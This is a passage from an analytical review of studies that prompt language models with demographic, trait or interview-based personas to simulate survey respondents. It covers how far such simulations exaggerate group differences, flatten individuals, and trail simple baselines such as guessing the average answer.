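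For comparison, Hu and Collier ran a regression on how 2,728 Americans had voted in the 2012 presidential election, and the persona variables explained 71.9 per cent of the variance. Those variables included attitudes and behaviour as well as basic demographics, so the figure does not show how much demographics explain alone. In Calvo and colleagues' regressions, demographics explained only about 13 per cent of the variance in votes. Hu and Collier suggest that political polarisation made the vote so predictable, but their choice of variables is probably the larger reason.

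They then asked language models to guess individual ratings in four of the datasets, with and without the rater's profile. The profiles hardly helped GPT-4, the best of the models. The share of variance its guesses explained fell from 56 to 53 per cent in one toxicity dataset, from 16 to 12 in another and from 34 to 33 for politeness, and rose from 3 to 5 for irony. Weaker models made smaller errors with a profile, but the information about the rater was not always the reason. In the first toxicity dataset, a profile raised the share explained by Llama-2-70b from 17 to 40 per cent, although the raters' characteristics explained only 3 per cent of the variance. Most of that gain must have come from something else. Perhaps the longer prompt led the model to use the rating scale more sensibly.

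To see when personas help, Hu and Collier chose 21 questions from the election survey, on subjects from same-sex marriage to how often people pray. They tested each question with two sets of persona variables, on 600 respondents. The better a regression on those variables predicted people's answers, the better the language models did. One of the best, Tulu-2-dpo-70b, captured 81 per cent of the variance that the regression explained, even though the regression had been fitted to the real answers and the model was not given them. But when the variables explained less than 10 per cent of the variance, the models' guesses often explained none. Demographics alone explain close to 10 per cent of the variance in answers to an average opinion question.

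*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion about whole populations. It compared the distributions of simulated and real answers to questions from the general social surveys of the United States and Germany and from both countries' samples in the World Values Survey. From each survey, it used the ten questions on which people disagreed least and the ten on which they disagreed most. Without personas, the six models did better on the questions where people mostly agreed, but with personas they did better on the divisive ones.

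Each persona had five attributes, and choosing the five survey answers that correlated most strongly with the question worked best. Asking the language model to choose gave worse results. The best five could come from anywhere in the survey, and only 28 of the 337 variables in the American World Values Survey were socio-demographic. The study is therefore good evidence for personas that contain relevant facts, but it provides little evidence about personas that contain only age, sex, race and education.

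### Seven models and the SCOPE personas

Venkit and colleagues compared demographic personas with richer ones. They wrote several personas for each of their 124 participants, based on that person's survey answers. Seven models then answered 72 multiple-choice questions in the person's place. The questions covered online and civic behaviour, values and daily habits.

The table shows GPT-4o's results. The correlation is between each participant's answers and the model's across the questions, averaged over participants. Exact matches are the percentage of questions on which the participant and the model gave the same answer. "Life stories" are participants' written accounts of their lives and work.

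| Persona | Correlation | Exact matches | Demographic accentuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.448 | 20.5% | not measured |
| Demographics only | 0.624 | 35.1% | +101% |
| Demographics and life stories | 0.642 | 37.7% | +8% |
| Demographics and traits | 0.656 | 38.6% | +75% |
| Full persona (all of these and more) | 0.667 | 39.7% | −6% |
| Summary written by the model (1,000–1,500 words) | 0.649 | 38.1% | −38% |
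| Traits only | 0.624 | 38.0% | −71% |
| Traits and life stories, no demographics | 0.658 | 39.7% | −56% |

The last column measures how far simulated answers follow demographic likeness more closely than real ones do. Venkit and colleagues recalculated the participants' pair correlation of 0.132 with the simulated answers and expressed the difference as a percentage:

Demographic accentuation = (simulated pair correlation − human pair correlation) ÷ human pair correlation × 100

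When GPT-4o was given only demographics, the simulated correlation was 0.266, about twice the human one. By the conversion used for the human data, demographics would explain about 21 per cent of the variance in an average simulated answer, compared with 10 per cent for real people. The simulated figure would be higher if simulated answers to different questions overlap more than real ones do.

The first column makes the results look better than they are. Even without a persona, the correlation is 0.448, because some answers are more common than others regardless of who is answering. Adding demographics improves the results more than any later step, but a persona with only traits produces exact matches as often as one with only demographics, or slightly more often. Much of the gain from adding demographics may therefore come from having the model answer as a person at all. For example, one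 question asks how often the participant uses AI tools, which a language model without a persona cannot sensibly answer.

The full persona adds another 4.6 points to the exact matches. Venkit and colleagues list online and civic behaviour among its contents, and 37 of the 72 test questions are about the same topics. The model is unlikely to have copied its answers from the persona, because it would then have got nearly all of those 37 questions right. It got 44 per cent of them right, compared with 41 per cent from demographics alone.

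The other models show that GPT-4o's doubling is common but not universal.

| Model | Exact matches, demographics only | Accentuation, demographics only | Exact matches, full persona | Accentuation, full persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | +101% | 39.7% | −6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.0% | +116% | 40.0% | +18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.3% | +54% | 35.5% | −49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.8% | +56% | 25.6% | −12% |
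| DeepSeek R1 | 31.4% | +5% | 37.2% | −36% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.3% | +108% | 32.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3 | 21.4% | +98% | 21.7% | −19% |

In every model, the correlation with participants' answers was higher with the full persona than with demographics only. Correlations ranged from 0.545 to 0.627 with demographics only and from 0.586 to 0.667 with the full persona. Exact matches rose much less consistently, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by four points.

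The accentuation figures for DeepSeek R1, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 may be too high. The differences and percentages that Venkit and colleagues report for these three models imply a human correlation of about 0.107, not 0.132. Against 0.132, the figures for demographics-only personas would be about −15 per cent for DeepSeek R1, +69 per cent for GPT-5.1 and +60 per cent for Qwen3. Six of the seven models would still exaggerate, but only two by a factor of two.

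### Exaggeration within racial groups

Venkit and colleagues made the same comparison within each racial group.

| Group | Real answers | Simulated, demographics only | Simulated, full persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.155 | 0.446 | 0.161 |
| African American | 0.208 | 0.449 | 0.175 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.076 | 0.252 | 0.065 |
| Asian | −0.004 | 0.216 | 0.095 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | −0.005 | 0.250 | 0.081 |

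With demographics only, the simulated correlation is 0.18 to 0.29 higher than the real one in every group. Everyone in a group has the same race, so the racial label can't explain why some members' simulated answers are more alike than others. Something else in the profile, such as political orientation, religion or occupation, must be responsible.

The simulated correlation exceeds the human one in all five groups, and both figures come from the same profiles. This makes the excess more believable than the differences between groups, which are too small to give those differences much weight. Venkit and colleagues say the effect is especially pronounced in groups where demographic similarity between real people means little, such as Asian participants. But the largest absolute excess is among white participants (0.29), and percentages are meaningless when the human correlation is about zero.

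### Why a label leads to exaggeration

Suppose that, among real people, the variation between groups is 0.10 and the variation within them is 0.90, so the between-group share is 10 per cent. If a model doubles the variation between groups to 0.20, the share rises to 18 per cent (0.20 out of 1.10). The share also rises to 18 per cent if the model keeps the variation between groups at 0.10 but halves the variation within them to 0.45 (0.10 out of 0.55). A simulation can therefore overstate how much demographics explain either by making groups too different from each other or by making their members too similar. Venkit and colleagues' measure does not distinguish between the two.

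Real people of the same age, sex and education answer surveys differently because they have different values, histories and friends. A demographic profile includes none of these, so a language model's answers can vary only with the profile and the randomness in how the model picks its words.

A model can avoid exaggerating the differences between groups. Suppose that 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B say yes to a question, the groups are equal in size, and a model has learned these figures exactly. If it answers yes 60 per cent of the time for A and 40 per cent of the time for B, the between-group share of the variance is 4 per cent, as among real people. If it always gives the most likely answer, everyone in A says yes, everyone in B says no, and the share is 100 per cent. In practice, models fall between these extremes. Simulated figures of 80 and 20 per cent give a share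 of 36 per cent, and figures of 64 and 36 per cent are enough to double the share to about 8 per cent.

On a yes/no question, a group's average determines how much its members' answers vary, so a model that makes the answers too similar must also get the average wrong. On a scale from 1 to 10, a model could match a group's average of 6 by answering 6 for every member, even if their real answers vary.

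The way developers train models may push them towards a single answer. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment* cites work by Hu and colleagues that compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with models also trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained models did best on questions where most people agreed, and the base models did best where people were divided. Training an assistant rewards one good reply, but simulating a population requires many different replies in the right proportions.

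Social scientists have criticised the results on ethical as well as statistical grounds. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that language models used in place of human participants can harmfully misportray identity groups and flatten them, that is, represent a group's members as all alike. Hu and Collier offer flattening as one explanation for why personas helped so little in their tests.

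Models' personas also vary less than people in longer texts. Venkit and colleagues asked participants and models for short creative pieces, such as an invented holiday, and measured how much the pieces differed in meaning from one another. The average difference was 0.191 for people and 0.169 for the models' personas. Among the personas, those given only demographics came closest to the human pieces on a combined score for diversity, novelty, complexity and coherence. Adding more detail about a person improved the multiple-choice answers but did not make the creative writing more like people's.

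Adding personal details should reduce accentuation because the details vary within demographic groups, and it did in most of the seven models. But a negative figure is not necessarily good, since a model that answered at random would show no link between demographics and answers and would score −100 per cent. GPT-4o scored −56 per cent for personas without demographics, which means that the simulated people's backgrounds mattered less to their answers than real people's do.

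### Simulated people who resemble nobody

A simulation can get every question's totals right and still contain few realistic people. Suppose half of a group prays daily and half approves of abortion, but few people do both. If a model assigned each answer to a random half of the simulated people, both totals would be correct, but about a quarter of them would pray daily and approve of abortion.

Kumagae and Kaneko measured how closely simulated respondents resemble real ones across 100 questions. The real answers came from the World Values Survey's American sample and the 2024 American National Election Studies. They grouped respondents by up to eight attributes at a time, including party and ideology for the election survey. For each group, a model simulated 100 respondents. It answered one question at a time, with up to three of the same simulated respondent's earlier answers in the prompt.

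They then found the closest simulated respondent to each real one, with distance being the average difference per question. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, which only one real person in twenty exceeds, and compared it with the distance between real people:

Respondent coverage gap = (95th percentile of the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one) ÷ (95th percentile of the distance from each real person to the nearest other real one)

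A gap of 1 means the simulated people match the real sample as well as a second sample of real people would. The further the gap rises above 1, the worse the simulation covers the people who are hardest to match.

Kumagae and Kaneko compared six language models with two statistical methods fitted to the real answers. "Independent draws" picks each answer at random from the group's real answers to that question, ignoring the respondent's other answers. A copula also reproduces how the answers to pairs of questions are related.

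| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Six language models, each question's totals corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

All six models did worse than independent draws, a method that ignores how one person's answers are related. This comparison favors the statistical methods, which had access to the real answers, while the models had only a profile. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore corrected the models' answers so that the totals for each question matched the group's real totals. After this correction, the models beat independent draws by a small margin, so they contain some information about which answers go together, but they still did worse than the copula.

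Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-4-12B and Gemini Flash-Lite produced simulated people close to typical real respondents but none that matched the unusual ones, a failure called flattening. On the election survey, the other three models (GPT-5.4-nano, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b) produced some people who were unlike any real respondent. Kumagae and Kaneko equate this with what Wang and colleagues call misportrayal.

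Even with 10,000 simulated people for each 100 real ones, three models had larger gaps on the World Values Survey (1.09 to 1.13) than independent draws (1.00). Stronger models did a little better. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller gaps than independent draws, by at most 0.016, but larger gaps than the copula. When models reasoned for longer before answering, their simulated people became more alike. Showing the model all of the respondent's earlier answers reduced the gap in every case, but it was still larger than the copula's.

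These tests cover only American respondents and ordinary prompts. They also focus on the 5% of people who are hardest to match, so a simulation that describes most people well could score badly.

### Are accurate group averages enough?

Most of these criticisms concern individuals, and defenders of silicon samples can reply that they never needed to predict individuals accurately. Argyle and colleagues claimed only to match groups, and Venkit and colleagues say that they do not propose replacing people. A pollster estimating the national share in favour of a policy does not need each simulated person to give the same answer as the real person with that profile, as long as the errors cancel out.

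Moderate exaggeration by itself does little harm to such totals. Suppose that group A makes up 70 per cent of the population and 60 per cent of it says yes, while 40 per cent of group B says yes. The true total is 54 per cent. If a model exaggerates the two figures to 64 and 36 per cent, roughly the doubling found with GPT-4o, the total is 55.6 per cent. The error of 1.6 points is smaller than the sampling error of many polls, and it disappears if the groups are equal in size. If the model exaggerates the figures to 80 and 20 per cent, the total is 62 per cent, an error of 8 points.

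The defence is weaker when the aim is to compare groups. In the same example, the gap between A and B grows from 20 to 28 points, which overstates it by 40 per cent, even though the total is nearly right. Estimating how groups differ is one of the main reasons to give a model demographic profiles. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) uses the World Values Survey to examine "subgroup fidelity", meaning how well simulated answers match particular groups as well as the whole population.

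Errors that all groups share distort totals the most, because they can't cancel out. In one simulation of the 2024 presidential election, personas written by a language model had the Democrats winning every state. Demographic weighting can't correct this, because it only changes the size of each group, and the model got the support within groups wrong. Newer models have not removed the problem. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared two ways of producing silicon samples with GPT-5.4, one much quicker and cheaper than the other. The quicker method matched the human samples at least as well, but both differed meaningfully from them.

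Venkit and colleagues' second test is the most relevant to the defence because it scores personas against groups. They had GPT-4o answer 441 questions from SimBench, a benchmark that combines 20 large surveys and behavioural datasets. An answer counted as correct if it was the most common one among real people in the matching demographic group.

| Persona | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8% |
| SimBench's default persona | 43.6% |
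| Nvidia's invented Americans | 49.6% |
| SCOPE, demographics only | 51.8% |
| SCOPE, demographics and traits | 53.1% |
| Nvidia's, with SCOPE details added | 53.3% |
| SCOPE, demographics and life stories | 55.7% |
| SCOPE, full persona | 58.4% |

A model could score 100 per cent on this test by giving every member of a group that group's most common answer, so flattening does not lower its score. Even so, the demographics-only personas missed that answer nearly half the time. Full personas scored higher, but the gain is hard to interpret. Details of one woman's life should not help a model work out what most women of her age and education think, so the extra text may be improving the answers in some more general way.

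A researcher who wants to know, for example, whether trust in the courts goes with support for longer sentences needs more than accurate totals. Each simulated person's answers must also fit together, and Kumagae and Kaneko's models fell short on this even after correction. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment* also cites Bisbee and colleagues (2024), who could not recover known regression coefficients from persona-prompted answers.

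Using a larger model does not reliably help. Larger models tended to do better in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment*, but Kumagae and Kaneko found no consistent pattern by size. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found that OLMo-2-7B simulated demographic groups better than Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times its size.

The most promising way to make the totals reliable is to calibrate simulated answers against some real ones, as in the American health and nutrition survey. But the researcher then needs real respondents to the same questions, and enough of them in each group if the group estimates matter. Calibration saves money by reducing the number of interviews, so the savings shrink as the number of groups grows. Where no real answers exist yet, researchers can follow Argyle and colleagues' suggestion and use silicon samples to explore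 hypotheses before paying for a human study. The models can be much less accurate for this purpose, since the human study can still reveal their errors.

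## Language models given traits, values or past answers

A language model given only demographics cannot distinguish two people with the same profile, so researchers have added interview transcripts, scores on personality and value questionnaires, and answers to earlier surveys. They often call a simulation of one particular person a "digital twin". SCOPE's full personas matched participants' answers only a few points more often than its demographic ones did, but that test covered only 124 people. Larger studies have since reported results that seem to conflict because the studies measure accuracy differently and because their descriptions vary in how closely they relate to the questions.

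### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

The best results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The current version of the paper uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, where earlier analyses used GPT-4o.

The participants were 1,052 American adults, recruited with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. An automated voice interviewer interviewed each person for about two hours, following a script from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study. It asked people to tell their life stories and give their views on social issues, and it made up its own follow-up questions. The average transcript has about 6,500 words. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and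 took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

For each participant, the model received one kind of description and an instruction to answer as that person. Park and colleagues removed the target questions from the survey records they gave the model. They also dropped 27 General Social Survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, leaving 150.

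| What the model received | Exact matches | As a share of the person's own consistency | Share of the gap between commonest answer and own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model: always the sample's commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview transcript | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
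| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| No model: the person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The interviews and the survey answers each improve on demographics by about nine points, and together they improve on them by twelve. Demographics and a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves each do little better than guessing the most common answer.

In their interviews, participants mentioned in passing the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who says they are a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Interviews helped most with questions on work, religion, class and well-being, while survey answers helped most with questions on attitudes.

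When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each two-hour interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. The remaining fifth still gave about three-quarters of the gain over always predicting the most common answer. With a bullet-point summary in place of the transcript, accuracy was 68.7 per cent, which suggests that the facts in the transcript matter more than the way people talk.

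Richer descriptions also improved predictions of the Big Five. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's average error fell from 0.65 with demographics to 0.47 with interviews and surveys. When people retook the questionnaire, their own answers differed by 0.30 on average. In the economic games, no description made the model's predictions more accurate than the sample average, and the interview and survey answers, if anything, made them slightly worse.

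Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. They have not released the interviews, so outside researchers can't rebuild the best simulations.

### A person's own consistency as the yardstick

The 2024 version of the paper reported that the simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as participants were at reproducing their own answers. The researchers calculated this score by dividing the model's accuracy by the person's own. This is reasonable, because if people match their own earlier answers only 79.5 per cent of the time, it would be unfair to expect a model to match them 100 per cent of the time.

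However, always giving the most common answer scores 75 per cent on this ratio, without any information about the person. The last column of the table is more useful because it measures improvement over that baseline. The best simulation closes two-thirds of the gap between the baseline and how consistently people repeat their own answers, while demographics close a twentieth.

People's consistency with their own earlier answers is also lower than the highest accuracy a model could reach. Suppose somebody would say yes to a question nine times in ten. They would give the same answer on two occasions 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always guessed yes for them would be right 90 per cent of the time. Their first answer is a weaker predictor because it includes random variation as well as their stable tendency. A model that scores 92 per cent of a person's consistency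 may therefore have more than 8 per cent left to gain.

### Guessing the average for everybody

Ahn and colleagues tested whether models that score well on accuracy can tell people apart. They compared the models with a baseline that always guesses the average of other people's answers to the same question.

Ahn and colleagues used four datasets, each with predictions from a model that other researchers had built for it. The first was Twin-2K-500, the survey in which the same people took part four times. The second, which they call the Megastudy, was a set of 19 new studies of the same pool of people, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The other two were Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 simulations of American voters and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments.

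| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the average | Variance around item means that the model explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American National Election Studies | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

Guessing the average answer was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets. The accuracy scores run from 0 to 100, but each dataset defines them differently, so they can only be compared within a row. On Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini reached 89 per cent of participants' own consistency, while guessing the average reached 93 per cent.

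A model can explain some of the differences between people and still do worse than a rule that explains none, because the last column is a squared correlation. It measures whether the model's predictions are higher for people who gave higher answers, and doesn't penalise predictions that are all too high or too low. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1's average answer to a question missed the real average by 8.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100. It could rank two people correctly and still be further from both their answers than a guess of the average would be.

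The predictions do contain a small amount of information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the Megastudy predictions among participants in the same study, the variance explained fell from 4.4 per cent to less than 0.04 per cent in every one of 10,000 reshuffles. In the election data, nearly all of the 10.8 per cent of variance explained came from the questions on party and ideology. GPT-3 explained about 20 per cent of the variance in each of those, but only 0.05 per cent in how patriotic people felt.

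Researchers can't always use the average instead, because it requires real answers to the same question, and a researcher who already has those may not need a simulation. But the comparison shows that high accuracy is no evidence that a model has captured anything about a particular person. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that used simulated answers in practice. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of those reported the average as a baseline.

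### Adding information step by step

Twin-2K-500 describes each participant in unusual detail, with answers to more than 500 questions, including 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive ability and 34 on economic preferences. Peng and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to use these records to predict how the same people would answer in the 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Earlier tests had relied on well-known experiments, which may have been in a model's training data, so Peng and colleagues included many new ones.

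| What GPT-4.1 received | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answer | Variance explained around item means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.080 | 0.10% |
| 14 demographic variables, including party and ideology | 74.6% | 0.145 | 2.19% |
| The full record | 74.8% | 0.197 | 4.44% |

Peng and colleagues calculated the accuracy and correlation, and Ahn and colleagues calculated the variance explained, using the 133 outcomes with ordered scales. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 62.9 per cent. The correlation is above zero even without a persona because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.

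Giving a language model 500 of a person's past answers improved accuracy by 0.2 points over giving it 14 demographic variables, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. It did improve the correlation between predicted and actual answers. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. From demographics alone, the model might guess 3 for both. From the full record, it might guess 3 and 5. Every guess is off by one point, but the full record puts the two people in the right order.

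The size of the improvement depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. The 4.44 per cent was measured at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely answer. At GPT-4.1's default temperature, the full record explained only 3.05 per cent and demographics 2.21, so random variation hid much of what the longer description added. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models explained between 2.2 and 3.4 per cent with the full record.

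These percentages are low partly because the outcomes are hard to predict from anything in the record. To find out how hard, Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the weights of its predictors to avoid fitting noise. In Twin-2K-500, this method had explained 15.35 per cent of the variance around item means, against 5.28 for GPT-4.1-mini. In the Megastudy it explained 9.00 per cent, against 4.44 for GPT-4.1.

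The regression had an advantage over the language models, because it was fitted to the answers that other people with similar records gave to the question it had to predict. Its result still shows that the records contain at least two to three times as much useful information as the models extracted. But the records also lack much of the information needed to predict people's answers. If about 61 per cent of the variance is stable in the Megastudy, as it is in Twin-2K-500, even the regression misses 85 per cent of the variance that is predictable in principle.

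### Fine-tuning on survey answers

If a model doesn't make good use of a person's record, fine-tuning it on real people's answers might help. This further training changes the model itself instead of the prompt. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' answers to the Twin-2K-500 questions, then tested it on the new studies.

GPT-4.1's answers varied too little, a well-known fault that fine-tuning largely corrected, raising their spread on a typical question from 63 to 93 per cent of that of real answers. But Ahn and colleagues found that the question-specific signal the model recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points of the variance to 1.7. In Toubia and colleagues' smaller model, fine-tuned on data from 500 people, this signal fell from 5.7 points to 0.5.

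This invented example shows how a model's answers can vary more realistically but match those of the people they represent less closely. Each number is an answer's distance from the average.

| Person | Real answer | Prediction before fine-tuning | Prediction after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20 | +6 | +18 |
| B | +20 | −2 | −14 |
| C | −20 | +2 | +14 |
| D | −20 | −6 | −18 |

Both sets of predictions average +2 for A and B and −2 for C and D, so they lean in the right direction by the same small amount. The predictions have a typical size of 4 before fine-tuning and 16 after it, which is closer to the real 20. But the predictions from before fine-tuning explain 20 per cent of the variance, and those from after it explain only 1.5 per cent, because the extra spread is unrelated to who the person is.

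Something like this seems to have happened in the Megastudy. Multiplying the spread of the predictions by their correlation with people's question-specific signal gives a rough measure of how much of the spread reflects real differences between people. This measure was about 0.13 human standard deviations before fine-tuning and 0.12 afterwards, so nearly all the added spread was unrelated to those differences. In Twin-2K-500, the same measure fell from 0.14 to 0.05, so the model also lost real signal.

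The extra spread probably arose because the fine-tuned GPT-4.1's answers depended more on details in each record, including many irrelevant to the question. Random word choice can't explain it, since the model ran at a temperature of zero. A model fine-tuned on answers to one set of questions can learn how varied people are, but it may not learn which details of a person's life matter for a different set. Fine-tuning also widened the typical gap between the model's average answer and the real one, from 8.6 points to 20.3.

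Results from SocSci210 support this explanation. A model fine-tuned on 170 of its studies explained 7.6 per cent of the variance in those studies but only 0.7 per cent in the other 40. GPT-4o-mini, which was not fine-tuned, explained 1.8 per cent in those 40.

Fine-tuning works much better when the model is trained on answers to the same questions it is tested on. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on some participants' answers to the General Social Survey and tested it on other participants. With interviews and survey answers in the prompt, it predicted 75.2 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 69.0 per cent before fine-tuning and 72.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. With only demographics in the prompt, the fine-tuned model got 62.2 per cent, so training on the same questions didn't help much without a good description of each person.

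A model trained this way does much the same job as the ridge regression, since it learns from other people's answers which facts about a person matter for each question. Older statistical methods can do nearly as well. Decision trees that used demographics and other survey answers, but not the interviews, got 72.6 per cent right.

### Do personality scores help?

Park's interviews and the Twin-2K-500 records mix many kinds of information, so they can't show what traits contribute. Stojanov (2026) tested traits directly in *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?* At the University of Otago in New Zealand, 177 people completed a questionnaire measuring 91 psychological constructs. GPT-4o then simulated each person twice, once from demographics alone and once from demographics and Big Five scores.

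The Big Five scores brought modest gains. Simulated answers moved slightly closer to each person's real answers, and their averages slightly closer to the real averages. The largest improvement was in the spread of simulated answers, which had been much too narrow. According to Ahn and colleagues, the average correlation between a person's real and simulated scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 depending on the persona, so the simulations explained at most about 8 per cent of the variance in a typical construct. The test should have suited traits well, because other psychological scales often overlap with the Big Five in content.

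The Megastudy's results on this point are mixed. Peng and colleagues also tested a shorter persona, which replaced the raw answers with summaries, such as a person's Big Five scores and how they ranked against other people's. At a temperature of zero, this persona explained 2.50 per cent of the variance, barely more than the 2.19 per cent for demographics. At the default temperature, it explained 3.69 per cent, against 2.21 per cent for demographics. Because the gap changes so much with a technical setting, these results are weak support for either side.

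*Beyond Demographics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses personality without measuring it. A language model guesses a person's Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 categories in a popular personality test, from their demographic profile. It then reasons through each question the way that type supposedly thinks. On American respondents to the World Values Survey, GPT-4o's accuracy was 38.1 per cent with this method, compared with 37.0 per cent with the best rival method. Another model, Doubao-1.5-pro, reached 47.0 per cent, compared with 31.5 per cent.

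However, a type that the model infers from age, education and other demographics can't add any information about the individual, so the gains must come from something else, perhaps from having the model reason in several steps before it answers. Agreement with real respondents also stayed low, at 0.09 to 0.15 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Value profiles

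*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of describing a person to a model that had to predict their judgements: demographics, a sample of the person's past judgements, and a "value profile", a short description of the person's values that another language model wrote from those past judgements. The tasks included American opinion polls, ratings of hateful or toxic comments, and moral questions.

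Sorensen and colleagues trained the same model, Gemma 2 9B, separately with each description and with none. They then measured how much each description raised the probability the model gave to the answers of people it had not seen in training. Past judgements gave the largest improvement. Value profiles kept more than 70 per cent of that improvement in the four largest datasets. Demographics generally added little, and often no more than would be expected by chance.

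The exception was the opinion polls, where demographics predicted answers better than value profiles did. Sorensen and colleagues think this is because their demographic variables included political affiliation. This suggests that value profiles would have done better in the polls too if political affiliation had not been counted as a demographic variable. Even in the polls, sorting people into four groups by value profile predicted their answers better than sorting them by ideology.

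But the model wrote these value profiles from the same kind of judgement that it then had to predict, so they aren't values in the sense of Schwartz's ten types. One profile in the toxicity task begins with "High tolerance for offensive language", which nearly restates how the person rated earlier comments. The study is therefore better evidence that past answers to similar questions are useful than that broad values are. It is also evidence that a short text can hold most of the information in those answers.

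Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, used "values" in a sense closer to the usual one. They turned each respondent's answers to some World Values Survey questions into descriptive sentences, then had a model answer other questions from the survey as that respondent. The questions they used for the descriptions are those behind a well-known map of world cultures, which places people on one scale from traditional to secular values and another from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

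One study tested 12 models on ten countries, including Ghana, Japan, Jordan and the United Kingdom. In most combinations of model and country, personas based on values predicted the country's average answers more accurately than demographic personas or an instruction to answer as a typical person from that country. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana that probably appear rarely in the models' training data. Adding a person's nationality greatly improved the demographic personas but made little difference to the value personas, which suggests that the values already contained most of the information nationality would add.

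Some of this advantage must come from the map and the test questions covering similar topics, as when values predicted Italian votes. The map's dimensions cover attitudes to religion, authority, family and politics, and the test questions covered religious values, ethics and politics. Abels and colleagues didn't test predictions for individuals, and they state that better country averages don't imply that such predictions would be accurate.

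Abels and colleagues also widened the spread of the simulated answers. Raising the temperature spreads a model's answers over more of the scale, but it also moves the average towards the middle. They therefore multiplied the probability of each answer by a factor that rises or falls steadily along the scale, choosing the slope that kept the average unchanged. The resulting distributions matched real ones much better, which shows that a model can reproduce the spread of answers more closely without any further information about the respondents.

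### Where a richer persona helps

The simplest explanation for Park's good results and the Megastudy's poor ones is that a description of a person helps when it includes information closely related to the question. Park's model predicted answers to the General Social Survey from the person's other answers to the same survey and from a long conversation about their life and opinions. In the Megastudy, the model had to predict reactions to new situations from personality scales and reasoning tests.

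A comparison within one dataset, Twin-2K-500, supports this. On ten questions about whether participants supported certain policies, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 13.4 of about 56 available points of question-specific signal. On 29 questions unrelated to policy, it recovered 0.4 of about 50. The participants' records included party and ideology, which bear directly on policy. Ahn and colleagues warn that the comparison can't show whether the records lack the relevant information or the model fails to use it. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, found lower correlations for political outcomes than for others. But their political outcomes included some unusual judgements, such as what people think of somebody who donates to both parties.

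The Dutch results for past answers are less encouraging. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used the LISS panel, which has surveyed the same households for years. They built personas for 500 people from their background and their answers before 2023, then predicted their answers to the panel's regular questionnaires in 2023. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4. The last column gives the distance between the distributions of simulated and real answers, where 0 means they are identical.

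| What the model received | Exact matches | Distance from the real distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background variables | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and a summary of past answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus the past answers closest in meaning to the question | 53.1% | 0.306 |

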